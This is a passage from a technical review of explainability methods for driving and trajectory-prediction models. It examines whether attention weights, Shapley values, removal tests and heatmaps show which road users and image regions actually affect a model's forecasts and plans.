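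| Vehicle | Weight | Value | Contribution (weight × value) | Output if the vehicle is removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 2.92 | +1.88 |
| Second | 0.24 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.09 | −0.96 |
| Third | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 | +0.10 |

The first vehicle has the thickest line, but the second contributes by far the most to the output. Removing the first vehicle still changes the output most, because most of its weight passes to the second. Even the third vehicle, which contributes nothing, has a small effect because it takes weight from the others. Which car mattered most therefore depends on whether we mean its contribution to the output or the effect of removing it.

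Zhu, Wulff and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction*, criticise attention-based explanations of transformers for ignoring the size of the values. Their method, which they apply to camera images, multiplies each attention weight by the length of the transformed value vector and makes other corrections. In the example, this multiplication would correctly identify the second vehicle as the main contributor, but it would give the first vehicle almost no importance, even though removing that vehicle nearly triples the output.

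### What else a line leaves out

Like an attention map, a line to another vehicle doesn't show how that vehicle affects the driving decision. Leurent and Mercat trained one policy on a road without priority and another on a priority road, then started both in the same situation. The first gave way to oncoming vehicles, and the second drove more aggressively because it had learned that others would yield. An oncoming car is relevant to both policies, so a thick line to it is compatible with either yielding or going first.

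Drawing the heads in two colours doesn't show how the network combines them. Suppose the green head gives a car a weight of 0.8, the blue head gives it 0.2, and the car's value is 1 in both. If the next layer multiplies the green output by 1 and the blue output by 10, the car contributes 0.8 through the thick green line and 2 through the thin blue one. The next layer can also multiply the two outputs by numbers of opposite sign, so their contributions partly cancel.

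The lines also omit the residual path, which carries the ego vehicle's encoding around the attention heads in step 6. The three lines would look the same whether that encoding added 10 or 0.1 to the output of 1.05 in the example, but removing the first vehicle would raise the total by 17% in the first case and more than double it in the second.

Weight on the ego vehicle is particularly hard to interpret. At the end of one of Leurent and Mercat's episodes, after the last car had passed, the attention settled on the ego vehicle. Its own speed or position might have become important, or it might have received the weight only because the other vehicles' scores had fallen and the weights must sum to one. The second explanation seems more likely, since the ego vehicle's features reach the decoder through the residual path anyway. An engineer could check by replacing the ego vehicle's value with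 an average one while leaving the residual path unchanged.

*VISTA* shows a similar pattern for one pedestrian. The weights start out almost equal, then shift towards the pedestrian's own entry and the only other person on a possible collision course. Letting pedestrians place weight on themselves does have an advantage over Vemula and colleagues' design, because the weights on other people can then all be low at once.

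### Weights that need not sum to one

Replacing the softmax with a sigmoid removes the competition between agents, as it does between image regions. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, which sum to 2.11, and removing the first agent leaves the other two weights unchanged. The weights still don't account for the value vectors or later layers.

*Holistic Transformer* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a sigmoid for the attention weights in a trajectory predictor because several lanes, or none, may be relevant to a road user. The weights apply to lanes instead of vehicles. Training also pushes them towards labels of the lanes that the road user went on to follow, so a weight of 0.9 roughly means that the road user is likely to take that lane. The labels, rather than the sigmoid, give these weights a clearer meaning than most attention weights have.

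*Curb Your Attention* (Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues, 2024) keeps the softmax and adds gates. A separate network estimates whether each agent causally affects another and produces a gate between 0 and 1, which multiplies the softmax weight. If the gates in the example are 0, 1 and 1, the weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 become 0, 0.24 and 0.09.

A vehicle can still affect the output when its gate is closed, because the softmax comes before the gate and still gives that vehicle a share of the attention. The output is 0.98 with the gated vehicle in the scene and 2.92 without it. Later layers may compensate for some of this difference. The gates did make forecasts less sensitive to removing vehicles that human annotators had labelled as irrelevant. However, Ahmadi and colleagues compared individual gates with the annotators' labels, not with the effect of removing each vehicle.

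### Comparing the weights with removal

Few studies directly compare social attention with the effect of removing road users. In the most thorough, *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) tested PlanT 2.0, a transformer that plans from a list of objects. They deleted each object in turn in more than 80,000 CARLA scenes and recorded how far the planned speed and path changed.

PlanT 2.0 numbers the positions in its list of objects, so reordering the objects can change the plan. To allow for this, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez counted an object as relevant only if removing it changed the speed by more than 2.0 metres per second or the path by more than 1.5 metres on average. In 99% of their reordering tests, the changes stayed below these limits.

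They combined the attention weights from eight layers, with eight heads each, in three ways, by using only the last layer, by adding up all the weights, and by attention rollout. Then they ranked the objects by score and looked for the first large drop. For example, if the scores are 10, 9, 4 and 3 and the required ratio is 2, the drop comes after the second object, so the method selects the first two. If no drop is large enough, it selects nothing.

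The last layer alone did worst. Rollout made fewer false selections than the sum but missed more relevant objects. These are the best results for the sum, where recall is the share of relevant objects that the method selected and precision is the share of selected objects that were relevant:

| Road | Recall, one relevant object | Recall, two relevant objects | Precision, one selected | Precision, two selected |
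|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single lane, straight | 98.3% | no such scenes | 27.9% | 25.8% |
| Several lanes, straight | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% | 18.5% |
| Single lane, junction | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% | 49.4% |
| Several lanes, junction | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% | 47.3% |

The recall figures use a required ratio of 1.1 and the precision figures use 2.0, so the method can't achieve both sets of figures at once.

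When only one object was relevant, attention usually identified it. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez attribute much of this success to attention's tendency to fall on the vehicle directly ahead, perhaps because PlanT 2.0 learned from a rule-based driver that adjusts its speed to that vehicle. This tendency can mislead at junctions. In one scene, attention fell on a vehicle ahead that was leaving the junction and had no relevant effect, and the method missed a vehicle crossing the ego vehicle's path.

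The selection rule probably explains much of the drop to about 48%, which they interpret as evidence that attention struggles to identify several relevant objects. With a required ratio of 1.1, the list ends after the first object whenever its score is more than 10% above the second. A method that selects one object can find at most half of two relevant objects, so 48% is close to the maximum. A better test would measure how often the two relevant objects have the two highest scores.

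The low precision is more damaging to attention as an explanation. On straight roads, about three quarters of the objects that the method singled out had no relevant effect on the plan. Some may still have mattered a little, since a car that slowed the plan by 1.5 metres per second would count as irrelevant. Others may have been redundant, as in a queue, where deleting the nearest car leaves the next one to brake for. But these two reasons probably don't account for all the false selections, and a thick line to the car ahead doesn't necessarily mean that the plan would change much without it.

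Earlier evidence was more favourable but less direct. Schmidt, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *CRAT-Pred*, tested whether attention selects useful vehicles. They took the vehicles with the highest attention weights in their trajectory predictor, then trained and tested a separate predictor using only those vehicles. It performed better with these vehicles than with the same number of nearest vehicles. With five, seven or nine selected vehicles, it also predicted positions more accurately than with all the vehicles in the scene, of which there were more than 15 on average.

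The comparison with the nearest vehicles is a valuable control. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez use no similar control, such as always choosing the car ahead. The result shows that the weights contain information about which vehicles help to forecast the target's path, but not how much each vehicle affected the predictor that produced the weights. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) measures how individual agents affect several predictors' accuracy, but doesn't compare these effects with attention weights.

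*SocialCircle* (2023) adds road users instead of removing them. It places artificial neighbours near a pedestrian and shows that both the attention scores and the predicted path change. The effect on the path weakens as the neighbour moves away. These are selected examples, and the scores are assigned to directions around the pedestrian, not to individual people.

Outside driving, *GraphToolbox* compares graph attention with how much its electricity forecasts change when neighbouring regions are hidden. Averaged over three training runs, attention weights were higher for neighbours with larger effects, but the effect of any particular neighbour varied between runs. An explanation of one trained network may therefore apply poorly to a retrained version.

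PlanT 2.0 is also much deeper than Leurent and Mercat's network, which made these line drawings familiar in driving and whose lines come from a single attention layer. Jain and Wallace found that attention agrees more closely with other measures of importance in simple text networks, so Leurent and Mercat's lines may match the effects of removing vehicles better than PlanT 2.0's weights do. Deleting one vehicle at a time from their simulated junction would be an easy way to test this.

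## Whether trajectory predictors use the agents around them

A line drawn to a neighbouring car in a social attention plot is informative only if that car affects the forecast. Deleting one car at a time can miss the effect of cars that provide redundant information, so some researchers use Shapley values, which average an agent's effect over many combinations of the other agents. They found that some trajectory predictors hardly benefit from neighbours, and that others benefit from a few neighbours while many more make the forecast worse.

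### Shapley values for road users

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the agents in a scene. Let n be the number of agents, S any group of them that doesn't include agent i, and v(S) the model's error when its input contains only the agents in S. Agent i's Shapley value is then:

```
φ_i = Σ_S  [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]
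```

The first bracket is the share of all orders of arrival in which exactly the agents in S come before agent i. The second is the change in error when i is added to S. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in error from adding agent i, taken over all orders of arrival.

Suppose a model forecasts the path of a car near a cyclist and a parked van. Its error is 2.0 metres without either neighbour, 1.0 with only the cyclist, 1.6 with only the van and 0.8 with both.

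| Order of arrival | Change from the cyclist | Change from the van |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist first | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Van first | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.9 | −0.3 |

The two values add up to −1.2, the difference in error between having both neighbours and having none. An agent that never changes the error gets a value of zero. Shapley values also register neighbours whose effects are redundant. If either neighbour alone had lowered the error to 0.8, deleting them one at a time would have shown no effect for either, but each would have a Shapley value of −0.6.

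To compute v(S), one has to remove agents from the input. Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, do this by cutting edges in the graph. Many predictors compute a feature vector E_ij for the edge between the target agent i and each neighbour j, and then average these vectors:

```
average_i = Σ_j A_ij E_ij / Σ_j A_ij
```

A_ij is 1 if the model treats j as a neighbour and 0 otherwise. Setting it to 0 removes j from both sums, as if j were not in the scene, so j's track needs no substitute. The target's own past has no edge to remove, so Makansi and colleagues replace it with the track of a stationary agent.

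These studies often use two error measures, minADE and negative log-likelihood. Most predictors output several candidate paths, and minADE is the average distance between the true path and the closest candidate. Negative log-likelihood is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the true path, so a higher density gives a lower error.

Because v(S) is an error, the Shapley values in these studies measure how much an agent improves the forecast's accuracy, not how much it changes the forecast. Kim and Canny's causal filter has the same limitation.

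### Predictors that relied on the target's own past

Makansi and colleagues tested Trajectron++, PECNet and Social-STGCNN, three predictors that each have a component for interactions between agents. They used ETH-UCY (pedestrian recordings), the Stanford Drone Dataset, or SDD (people and vehicles on a campus), and nuScenes (driving in Boston and Singapore). For each forecast, they took the contribution of the most helpful neighbour, then averaged these contributions over each dataset to get a "social interaction score".

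The score was close to zero on all three datasets, while the target's own past contributed by far the most. A random agent added from another time or another scene contributed almost exactly as much as the real neighbours did.

Removing all the neighbours at once gave the same picture. These are minADE values, which are comparable only within a row because the datasets use different units:

| Predictor | Dataset | With neighbours | Without neighbours |
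|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | ETH-UCY | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Trajectron++ | SDD | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Trajectron++ | nuScenes | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Trajectron++ | Basketball | 4.86 | 6.62 |
| PECNet | SDD | 9.29 | 9.28 |
| PECNet | Basketball | 7.95 | 9.78 |

The basketball data come from professional games, in which ten players constantly react to each other and to the ball. The predictors used neighbours on these data, and real players contributed much more than random ones. So the architectures can learn interactions, but doing so apparently helps little on the other datasets.

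Makansi and colleagues also built a stronger version of Trajectron++ with a separate edge for every neighbour and a deeper network for the target's past. On nuScenes, it reduced minADE from 0.49 to 0.26. The error was also 0.26 without any neighbours, which suggests that the improvement did not come from better treatment of interactions.

The averages don't quite support Makansi and colleagues' conclusion that the predictors are "unable to reason about interactions" on these benchmarks. If a neighbour improved the forecast by half a metre in one scene out of a hundred, the average gain would be 0.005 metres, which would be lost in rounding. Those few scenes could be the ones that matter for safety. Makansi and colleagues also caution that a small Shapley value doesn't show that a neighbour had no influence in the real scene, because the model may have failed to learn that influence.

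### Deleting agents that people judged irrelevant

Testing for that kind of failure requires knowing which neighbours matter. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) used human labellers, who watched 20-second recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and marked every agent that affected the recording vehicle. Five people labelled each scene, and an agent counted as "causal" if at least one of them marked it. This rule was deliberately generous, to make the remaining agents as safe to delete as possible. Even so, only 13% of agents in an average scene counted as causal, and a quarter of these were marked by just one person.

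Roelofs and colleagues then deleted all the other agents and reran three predictors. Those agents supposedly had no effect on the driver, so the forecasts should have stayed the same.

| Predictor | minADE before | minADE after | Average change, up or down | Change relative to minADE before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | 0.141 | 37.5% |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | 0.067 | 26.8% |
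| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | 0.101 | 25.7% |

The relative change in minADE ranged from 25 to 38%, including versions trained to predict all agents. Roelofs and colleagues averaged the size of the change in each scene regardless of its direction, so a rise of 0.2 in one scene and a fall of 0.2 in another give an average change of 0.2. The figure therefore doesn't measure lost accuracy. Overall minADE rose by about 2 to 8%, and for MultiPath++ it improved in 43% of the scenes. It barely changed in most scenes, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, and in some by up to eight metres.

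The change in minADE also depended on how many agents were deleted. Averaged over the predictors, deleting all the non-causal agents changed minADE by 0.131 metres, compared with 0.145 metres for deleting the causal ones. But when Roelofs and colleagues deleted only as many non-causal agents as there were causal ones, the change was 0.051 metres. For equal numbers of deleted agents, the predictors were therefore almost three times as sensitive to the agents that people considered relevant.

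They suggest several reasons for the remaining sensitivity. The predictors may have overfitted to accidental patterns, such as the number of cars in a distant car park, or may do badly on nearly empty roads because such roads were rare in training. They may also infer where the road is from the cars on it. In some scenes, deleting agents led to predicted paths that broke the rules of the road layout, even though the map was still in the input. A line to a parked car might then mean that the predictor is using the car to locate the edge of the road, and a viewer could easily mistake this for an interaction.

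### Labelled one by one, removed in groups

Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, object that labellers judged agents individually, but the test removes all the unmarked agents together. For example, the labelling instructions say that if the recording vehicle is behind a queue of five cars, labellers should mark only the car directly ahead. The test then deletes the other four, which leaves the car ahead with an open road. A predictor might reasonably forecast that both remaining vehicles will speed up, but the test compares its forecast with the path from the original recording and counts the difference as a fault.

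Rahimi and colleagues measured how often this happens in simulated crowds of pedestrians, where the same scene can be rerun without certain agents. When they removed more than two individually irrelevant neighbours together, the pedestrian of interest often took a different path.

Rahimi and colleagues then tested recent predictors on removals of a single neighbour, for which the simulation gives the true effect. The predictors' estimates were off by 0.024 to 0.049 on average for irrelevant neighbours, and by 0.33 to 0.72 for neighbours with a direct effect. The errors were about as large for neighbours who affected the pedestrian only through someone else. The researchers conclude that the predictors' main weakness is underestimating the effect of relevant neighbours, especially indirect ones.

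This correction is fair for single removals, but it doesn't invalidate the Waymo results. The true effect of an irrelevant neighbour in the simulation was below 0.02, so even an error of 0.03 is larger than the effect. The simulated scenes also had on average only 1.3 irrelevant agents among 13, whereas most agents in the Waymo scenes are irrelevant. Errors that hardly matter when one neighbour is removed could add up when all the cars in a car park are removed.

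The labels are still in use. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) trained four transformer predictors on Waymo scenes with fewer irrelevant agents and tested them on the most crowded 15%, with the irrelevant agents masked out. Their minADE was 23 to 35% higher than on ordinary scenes. This figure does measure a loss of accuracy, but it compares different scenes, and the crowded ones may be harder. A baseline that uses only the vehicle's own past, and so is unaffected by the masking, also did 6% worse. Testing the predictors on the same crowded scenes without the masking would show how much of the loss came from the missing agents.

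### Helpful and harmful neighbours

In 2026, Jost and colleagues returned to Shapley values, using newer predictors and measuring the contribution of each neighbour. They call a neighbour that lowers the negative log-likelihood a "Super Agent" and one that raises it a "Confounding Agent". They estimated the values by adding neighbours in random orders, because dozens of neighbours form too many groups to test.

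They then ran an insertion test, adding neighbours to the scene one at a time, from the most helpful to the most harmful. For QEANet, a predictor trained on nuScenes, the error fell steeply with the first few neighbours and then climbed again as the many harmful ones came in. Comparing the ends of this curve with its lowest point gives the results below. Lower is better for both measures:

| Predictor | Dataset | Measure | All neighbours | Only helpful ones | None |
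|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | nuScenes | Negative log-likelihood | 20.1 | 18.3 | 21.0 |
| LAformer | nuScenes | Negative log-likelihood | 36.9 | 32.2 | 38.5 |
| MTR | Waymo | minADE | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 |
| EDA | Waymo | minADE | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 |
| BeTop (two targets at once) | Waymo | minADE | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.221 |

In QEANet, the helpful neighbours improve the score by 2.7 compared with having none, and the harmful ones undo about two thirds of this gain. On the Waymo data, by contrast, MTR and EDA benefit a lot from neighbours and lose almost nothing to harmful ones. Jost and colleagues' figures suggest that the problem depends heavily on the model and the dataset, though they describe it as a general flaw of current predictors. However, the analysis of MTR and EDA leaves out scenes with more than 24 agents, where harmful neighbours might do more damage.

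The improvement from keeping only helpful neighbours also comes partly from how Jost and colleagues chose them. They needed the true path to tell which neighbours helped, and this selection would improve the score even if neighbours affected the forecast at random. Suppose that without neighbours a predicted path ends 1 metre to the right of the true one. One neighbour shifts it 0.3 metres to the left and another 0.3 metres to the right, both at random. With both neighbours the error is still 1 metre, but with only the "helpful" one it is 0.7 metres. A vehicle on the road couldn't make this selection because it doesn't know the true path.

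Jost and colleagues trained QEANet five times from different random starting values and counted how many of the five models each neighbour helped. The models agreed about as often as chance would produce. (If every result were a coin toss, all five would agree on about 6% of neighbours.) They should mostly have agreed if the neighbours' movements contained useful information. Noise in the forecasts doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because one trained model gave largely consistent results when run five times.

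This count weights a neighbour with a tiny effect the same as one with a decisive effect. Many neighbours probably have effects close to zero, and the signs of those effects may well depend on chance in training. The models could therefore disagree about most neighbours and still agree about the few that matter most.

The comparison with the human labels from *Causal Agents* has the same weakness. Neighbours that people had marked as relevant were only slightly more likely than chance to help MTR, and for the others the result was at chance. Jost and colleagues infer that the model does not prioritise relevant agents. However, removing all the relevant agents changed MTR's minADE by 61.7% on average, compared with 12.7% for removing all the irrelevant ones. MTR evidently depends much more on the relevant agents as a group, even if many of them individually make its forecasts worse.

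Makansi and colleagues found almost no contribution from any neighbour in 2021, whereas Jost and colleagues found sizeable contributions that partly cancel out. Either result would produce only a small difference in error between using all neighbours and using none, so telling them apart requires the values for individual neighbours. The social interaction score keeps only the most helpful neighbour in each scene, so it couldn't have revealed harmful ones, but helpful neighbours like those found for QEANet should have raised it well above zero. Both studies used nuScenes, so the newer predictors probably do respond more to neighbours, though this doesn't always improve their predictions.

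### Lines to neighbours that hardly matter

None of these studies measured attention weights, so they don't show directly that social attention is misleading. But they give a reason to doubt the usual reading of it, in which the normalised attention weight is described as "capturing the agent j's effect on the target agent i" (*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, a 2025 survey). Softmax weights over neighbours always sum to one. If a predictor like those tested in 2021 used them, a plot of the weights would still show lines, some of them thick, in scenes where removing every neighbour barely changes the prediction.

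A predictor's attention weights may differ greatly from how much it uses each input. In one part of the model in *Recall to Predict* (2026), about 42% of the attention falls on neighbours and less than 8% on the target's own history. The model may still depend more on the history, which mattered far more than the neighbours in the 2021 study. A model can give the history little attention if the history also reaches later layers by another route, as the ego vehicle's encoding does in ego-attention. Removing the neighbours and then the history would show which of them this model depends on more.

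Hazard, Bhagat and colleagues (2022), in *Importance is in your attention*, did compare attention with removal. They used LaneGCN, a predictor without softmax in its attention between agents, and scored each neighbour by the length of the vector that it adds to the ego vehicle's features. This is closer to a neighbour's contribution than a bare attention weight, because it includes the neighbour's features. In 2,000 recorded driving scenes, they removed the neighbour with the highest score, or the second or third highest, and correlated the score with the resulting change:

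| Neighbour removed | Correlation with change in predicted path | Correlation with change in error |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Second highest | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Third highest | 0.21 | 0.04 |

Hazard and colleagues regard this as evidence that attention identifies important agents. The correlations show that attention contains some information about influence on the output, at least for the top neighbour. It contains much less information about whether the neighbour makes the forecast better or worse, which even an accurate measure of influence wouldn't show.

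In half of the scenes, removing the top neighbour also turned the predicted path by no more than 0.002 radians, or about a tenth of a degree. The angle doesn't capture changes in speed, the most likely response to a car directly ahead. But in a few scenes the path moved by many metres, for instance because the model switched to a different branch at a fork. The score would be most useful if it picked out those scenes, and a correlation over all scenes doesn't show whether it does.

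Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argue that ordinary attention weights do not offer the advantages of Shapley values. Shapley values must add up to the total payoff, so Ethayarajh and Jurafsky take the sum of the weights as the payoff. When an input is removed, its attention passes to the other inputs and the sum stays the same, so by this measure the input contributed nothing even though its weight was above zero.

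"Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations" shows that attention flow, which treats attention weights as the capacities of a network of pipes, gives Shapley values for inputs in the same layer. But the paper computes the flow once and doesn't adjust it when an input is removed. Ordinary attention weights treated the same way would also be Shapley values, since each input would always add exactly its own weight to the sum. In both cases the payoff is an amount of attention rather than the accuracy of a forecast, so the result can't show whether a neighbour improved the forecast.

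### Causal attention gating

*Studying the Effect of Explicit Interaction Representations on Learning Scene-level Distributions* (2025) reports that leaving a network to work out interactions from training data alone is often not enough for good predictions. One remedy is to restrict which neighbours the network can use. In *Curb Your Attention*, Ahmadi and colleagues do this by gating the attention weights. During training, the model also adds noise wherever a gate is closed:

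```
output = (weights × gates) · V  +  α · (weights × (1 − gates)) · noise
```

Here V holds the neighbours' value vectors, and α sets the strength of the noise and is zero after training. A penalty pushes most gates closed, but closing the gate on an informative neighbour makes the forecast worse, so training tends to leave open the few gates that help most. A second training task hides parts of the agents' tracks and has the network reconstruct them from the agents it has linked. No human labels are needed.

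This procedure finds neighbours that help to predict the target's movement, but they do not necessarily cause it. Ahmadi and colleagues rely on Granger causality, under which agent A "causes" agent B if B's future can be predicted better from both agents' pasts than from B's past alone. If one of two cars waiting at a traffic light regularly set off slightly before the other, it would "cause" the other's movement by this definition, even if both were responding only to the light.

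With 4% of the possible links between agents open, deleting the agents that people had labelled non-causal changed the gated model's minADE by 9.9%, compared with 21.5% for MTR, which it is based on. However, the gated model's minADE on the original scenes was worse, at 0.389 compared with 0.339 for MTR. With 20% of the links open, the change was 16.0% and minADE on the original scenes was 0.362. On Waymo's standard benchmark, the gated model was about as accurate as MTR.

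Ahmadi and colleagues point out that a predictor that ignored all neighbours would score perfectly on this robustness test, so the better score doesn't show that the right gates are open. To check this, they compared the gates with the human labels, using a measure that is 1 for a perfect match and about the share of relevant agents for random gates. The gates scored 0.373. If about 13% of the agents were relevant, as in the Waymo scenes generally, this is well above chance but a poor match.

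The gates also don't explain all of the model's robustness. With every gate open, the model was still less sensitive to deletions than the other predictors, so training with gates must have changed the rest of the network too, which a picture of the gates would not show.

### The information bottleneck

Jost and colleagues tried a related remedy that doesn't decide which agents are causal. They inserted a module that compresses the neighbours' features before the rest of the predictor uses them. Let X be the neighbours' features, T the compressed version, Z the target's own state and Y its future path. Training then minimises:

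```
−I(Y; T | Z) + β · I(X; T | Z)
```

I(A; B | C) measures how much A reveals about B when C is already known. The first term rewards T for containing information about the future path that the target's own state lacks. The second penalises all information in T about the neighbours, and β sets the balance between the two. T should therefore contain little information about a neighbour whose movements don't help predict the path.

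The effect on accuracy was mixed. On Waymo, minADE improved from 0.673 to 0.664 for MTR and from 0.654 to 0.640 for EDA. It got worse for BeTop, from 0.988 to 1.018, and for LAformer, from 0.948 to 0.985. QEANet improved slightly, but it improved by a similar amount with no neighbours in its input, so the gain can't come from better use of neighbours.

Robustness improved more consistently. Adding noise to the input tracks changed LAformer's minADE by 0.35% instead of 1.06%. Removing irrelevant agents changed MTR's minADE by 11.6% instead of 12.7%, and EDA's by 14.8% instead of 17.0%. But removing relevant agents also changed minADE less, by 58.1% instead of 61.7% for MTR and by 65.6% instead of 72.7% for EDA. Jost and colleagues count this as an improvement too, but it could equally mean that the predictors now respond less to agents they should respond to.

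Which neighbours helped still varied between training runs, and relevant agents were no more likely to help than before. The only encouraging result was that the relevant agents that helped all five versions of MTR now helped more, with their average contribution going from about −0.5 to about −3. Jost and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck makes predictors more robust in general but does not enable them to distinguish causal agents from non-causal ones.

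Rahimi and colleagues address this more directly by training on known effects. Their simulation shows how much each neighbour changes a pedestrian's path, and they train the network so that removing a neighbour with a larger true effect changes its internal features more. In the simulation, this made the predictor's estimates of those effects more accurate. When they trained on simulated and real pedestrians together and tested on ETH-UCY, the average error fell from 0.517 to 0.494 metres. Mixing in simulated data without training on the known effects had already reduced it to 0.507. Nobody knows the true effects in the real recordings, so the better forecasts there don't establish that the network has learned which neighbours matter.

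## What a picture of important inputs leaves undetermined

Models that behave quite differently can share the same map, even when that map is correct, meaning that it marks exactly the regions and road users whose removal changes the output.

### What a correct map omits

If a van is bright on a heatmap, the model may be responding to the van's distance, speed, colour or lit brake lights, since all of these show up in the same pixels. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding Decision-Making of Autonomous Driving via Semantic Attribution* that maps of driving models show where the important features are but not what they represent, which users have to work out themselves. In one of their images a traffic light overlaps with a building, and a heatmap can't show which one mattered. Their method describes the image as a set of ellipses, traces importance back to the ellipses and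 gives each one a name, such as "traffic light" or "building". The names help to identify the object, but a red light and a green one get the same name, so it doesn't show whether the model responds to the colour.

Models can also register an object and get one of its properties wrong. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) pasted stationary cars into the ego vehicle's path in real driving scenes. They tested two vision-language-action models that write out their reasoning before they plan. Alpamayo 1.5 described the pasted cars as stationary in only 33% of cases, and Alpamayo 2 in only 24%. Theodoridis and colleagues suspect training has led the models to expect vehicles ahead to be moving. A map could correctly mark the pasted car every time, but an engineer would learn nothing from it about the mistake.

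Attention weights also don't show the direction of an input's effect, so a thick line to an oncoming car is consistent with both yielding to it and going first. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often explanations get the direction wrong in models that classify text or answer questions about photographs. They removed the input with the largest weight and checked whether the model's confidence in its answer fell. If it rose, the input had been lowering that confidence. Across six tasks, raw attention weights got the direction wrong most often, and multiplying them by gradients, which can be positive or negative, greatly reduced the errors. In a driving model, the brightest pedestrian on an attention map could likewise be lowering the score of the path the car takes.

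Two bright objects may matter separately or only in combination. Say a cyclist is approaching a van parked in the cycle lane and will have to swerve out in front of the ego vehicle. Let c and v be 1 if the cyclist and the van are present and 0 if they are not, and compare two planners:

```
separate planner:   slowing = c + v
combined planner:   slowing = 2 · c · v
```

Both planners slow by 2 in this scene. Shapley values give the cyclist and the van an importance of 1 each in either planner, and so do integrated gradients with an empty road as the baseline. But if the van drives off, the separate planner still slows by 1 and the combined planner doesn't slow at all, because only the combined planner depends on the relation between the cyclist and the van.

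Sometimes a planner acts because something is absent, as when it moves left because the left lane is empty. To show this, a map over the image would have to highlight bare asphalt, which a viewer could easily take for noise. Social attention can't show it at all, because an empty space has no entry in the list of road users. Testing this dependence requires putting a car in the empty lane and running the planner again, since there is no object there to delete.

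Other inputs never appear in the image, such as the car's current speed, the route command and whatever the network remembers from earlier frames. A map over the image divides importance only among parts of the image. Programs tend to rescale the map so that its brightest point is 1, as NVIDIA's method for PilotNet does. A rescaled map would look just as bright even if speed determined nearly all of the plan.

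Rescaling also hides how strongly the model reacted and what it would otherwise have done. Theodoridis and colleagues measured this directly by pasting standing and crossing pedestrians, as well as stationary cars, into scenes, changing only the pixels of the object and its shadow. Each model planned once for the original scene and once for the edited one, and the researchers checked both plans for collisions with the pasted object. The plan for the original scene shows what would have happened if the model had ignored the object.

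For four of the six models tested, the presence of a pedestrian raised the share of safe plans by at most 2.1 percentage points. In these four, where the car hit the object either way, the pedestrian lowered the impact speed by less than 2 km/h. The best result was for Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, where the share of safe plans rose by 35.7 points but 62% of the plans were still unsafe. The pedestrians weren't hard to see, since an ordinary object detector found the pasted objects in 99.3% of the front-camera images. A map that marked the pedestrian could be faithful for many of these plans, because the pedestrian did shorten them a little, but a viewer would probably think the car was about to stop.

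### One map, three policies

A car stops behind a van near a red light, and the map marks the van. The van's brake lights are on. At least three policies (rules from input to action) would produce both the stop and the map:

- Policy A stops for any near obstacle.
- Policy B stops for lit brake lights.
- Policy C stops for a vehicle ahead, which it takes as a sign that the traffic light is red.

Changing the scene separates them:

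| Change to the scene | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Remove the van | Goes | Goes | Goes |
| Switch off the van's brake lights | Stops | Goes | Stops |
| Replace the van with a barrier | Stops | Goes | Goes |

The usual test of a map is to remove the van, and all three policies pass it equally well. Removing the van also leaves the car first in line at a red light, where all three policies drive on because none of them responds to the light itself. But their other faults differ. Policy B would drive into a parked van and policy C into a barrier, so training data that fixes one might do little for the other.

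A finer map could distinguish policy B, because its importance should be on the lamps and not on the rest of the van. Many maps are too coarse for this. In Kim and Canny's network, neighbouring cells respond to largely the same pixels, and social attention gives the whole vehicle a single weight. Even a perfectly precise map might not distinguish A from C, since both can respond to the body of the van.

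Two changes were enough here because there were only three candidate policies. A fourth policy that stops for any large, dark shape would behave like policy A if the barrier were dark. An intervention rules out only policies that would have produced a different result, so someone has to think of the alternatives first.

The same ambiguity comes up with real recordings. In *Interpretable Self-Attention Temporal Reasoning for Driving Behavior Understanding*, Liu, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) used a network to classify stops by their cause (a traffic light, a pedestrian, a stop sign or congestion). They found the important regions by searching for parts of the video that lowered the network's score when blurred. In one stop for congestion, importance moved from the traffic lights to the vehicle in front as the car closed up on it. They regard this as a sign that the network attends to the true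 cause. A network that had found the cause would produce this shift, but so might one that responds to the vehicle simply because it fills more and more of the picture.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of the problem for methods with two properties. First, the values assigned to the features add up to the difference between the model's output for the actual input and its output for a baseline. Second, a feature that doesn't interact with the others gets the value it would get on its own. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

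A single input is enough to see what goes wrong. Let x be the closeness of the van, with x = 1 in the current scene and x = 0 for an empty road:

```
planner P:   braking = x
planner Q:   braking = 3x − 2x²
```

Both planners brake by 1 in the current scene and by 0 on the empty road, so the van gets an importance of 1 in each. If the van comes slightly closer, so that x = 1.1, planner P brakes harder, at 1.1, while planner Q brakes less, at 0.88. A positive importance therefore doesn't mean that increasing the input increases the output.

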